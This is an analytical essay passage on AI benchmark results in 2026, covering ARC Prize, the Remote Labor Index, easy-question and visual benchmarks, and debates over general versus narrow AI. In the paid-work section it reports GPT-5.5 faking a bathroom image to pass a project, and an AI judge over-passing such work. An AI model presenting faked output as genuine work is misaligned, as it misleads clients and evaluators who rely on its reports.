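By mid-November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Models from several other developers scored far lower, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. Some of these gaps may be due to differences in set-up, as the gap between Astra's own scores was.

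It is debatable which of Astra's scores is the fairer measure. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC Prize chose a generic set-up to expose models' shortcomings and make comparisons fairer, whereas commercial developers tune the software to each model. The two claims are better judged by looking at the model together with its software, since that combination does AI research. Astra's gain also shows that software can partly make up for a model's poor memory. But a game is short, and saved reasoning may help less with a job that takes months to learn.

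ARC Prize does not call Astra a general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work that clients had paid for. It collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers, each with the brief, input files and finished product. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis, and took the professionals 28.9 hours on average. Three human evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

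| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first result corresponds to 6 of the 240 projects and the last to 99. The early failures were often crude. Nearly 18% of the AI products had corrupted files, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

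Better test conditions account for some of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes later tests with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. But test conditions are unlikely to explain the latest jump. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out only about two months before Fable 5.2.

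The index leaves out work that requires talking to a client or cooperating with a team. Brand and Burnham add that its projects come with all the necessary information, while an office worker often has to find out what the job is. They expect that even an AI with very high scores would not replace whole jobs, and that workers would instead delegate tasks to it and check the results.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less likely to succeed at projects that take a professional longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, are therefore a poor guide to how long a task a model could handle in other fields.

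The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. On average, the judge agreed with people about older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A narrow system could use such a ranking to search for a general design, but the search would also reward designs that got better at producing these fakes.

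The 41.3% figure compares AI with a different specialist for each project, so it does not mean that AI has less than half of human ability. An architect who also had to animate an advertisement and arrange a song would probably complete far fewer than 99 of the 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their index measures AI against the combined skills of many people, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one educated adult. A model can therefore be broader than any single worker and still worse than a specialist at most jobs.

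### Hard theorems and easy pictures

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond what most professionals could do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions several results from 2026, including a proof that fluid flow can "blow up" in finite time under an outside force, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

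Models from the same year could fail to count coffee mugs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a group of mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar ones. Kelly and colleagues chose them partly because a wrong answer from a leading model would be surprising, so they were looking for weak spots rather than a fair sample of everyday problems.

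The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. Much of this drop is to be expected, because a model or person who gets 97% of easy questions right, with independent errors, would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. This may change soon, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months.

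However, models do at least as well as people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested whether people and models could work out distances and positions in a scene after something had moved. On real images, GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly, against 87.2% for people. On questions such as how many objects were near a given object, it scored 85.6% against 71.3%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

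One explanation for such uneven results is that AI learns best where a computer can check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. This explanation fits the mathematics, because software can verify a formal proof and developers can use the result of that check in training. It also fits the rejected research papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

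How easily answers can be checked doesn't explain every case. Models miscount the mugs without steam, even though the number is easy to check. Their success on freelance projects such as animated advertisements, which have no answer key, rose sixteenfold in about a year. Checkability seems to speed up progress without setting a firm limit on where it can happen.

### Whether general AI has arrived

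In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their view is plausible if a general intelligence can have serious gaps, as every person does, but much less plausible if it has to match people on nearly all cognitive tasks. Current models still have trouble with lasting memory and fail at most of the freelance projects they have been tested on.

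Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality is the wrong goal. In their view, people are specialised for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and feel general only because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player by human standards but a poor one compared with a computer. They would judge AI by how quickly it learns useful skills, including ones that people lack.

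Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have too little time, memory and data to handle more than a tiny part of all possible problems.

This is largely a dispute about what "general" means, much like Chollet's argument with Yudkowsky in 2017. The proposal to measure learning speed is more useful. By that measure, the best models already do better than the median person on ARC-AGI-3, although nobody has shown that they would learn a trade faster.

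Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to beat general ones, because a system with limited resources does better when it concentrates on one task. If they are right, a narrow AI should eventually design AI better than a general one does. The evidence is mixed. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the learning rule Disco103 are specialised and successful. But laboratories now use general-purpose language models for most of their automated research, because these models can read a paper, write the code and interpret the results.

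### Intelligence borrowed from people

All of these language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A sceptic could object that their intelligence comes from the people who produced that writing, so they do not show that anyone can build a mind from nothing.

The human writing used to train language models contains explanations and methods that took people thousands of years to work out, and evolution had to produce the writers first. No system that learned without human data has come close to the breadth of a language model.

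But borrowing can't explain everything the models do. A proof that nobody had found before was not in the training text, although many of its ingredients were. Goldfeder and colleagues note that systems can also surpass people without imitating them, through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, or through evolutionary search. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good data by training models on experience the models generate themselves. People borrow too. An engineer who learned calculus from a textbook would probably never have invented it alone.

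The objection supports the claim that general AI has to take something from people, if only their writing. This is weaker than the claim that only emulation can work, which means that engineers must scan a brain to build general AI. A model trained on the writing of millions of people is built without scanning or copying anyone's brain. If such a model became a general AI, it would disprove the stronger claim, however much it had learned from people's writing.

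If human writing supplies much of a general AI's breadth, a narrow AI designing one has less to invent. It needs to find a system that learns well, and that system can get its general knowledge from the text.

The text also provides a surprisingly broad evaluator. Engineers can score a model by how well it predicts the next word in passages it has not seen, and those passages can cover almost any subject people write about. The score improves gradually, so it can distinguish between two very weak models. An IQ test could not do that for bacteria, which was the problem Clune described. A narrow search loop could use this score without understanding any of the text.

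An evaluator that scores how well a model predicts text still has large gaps. A model can predict text well yet be unable to remember last week's work, and a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce human mistakes. The designer also deserves less credit when more of the model's ability comes from the text.

### How well the old labels fit

"Narrow" no longer accurately describes the language models that laboratories use for AI research. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI was not task-specific in the way a calculator is, even though the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in their test. The leading models now prove theorems, learn unfamiliar games and complete commissioned work in many trades. The term still fits Disco103, which can only train other programs to act for rewards.

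"Sub-human" fits better, but how well depends on whom the models are compared with. In the best public result, a model still falls short of a competent professional in the relevant field on about 59% of the freelance projects, and models are less dependable than people at some simple visual tasks. Compared with one professional who had to attempt every kind of task, a leading model would probably do better at most work with text, code or mathematics, but worse at jobs that require months of learning from experience. Laboratories' internal models may be stronger. If models keep improving at the present rate, "sub-human" could stop being accurate before anyone has seen a narrow system design a general one.
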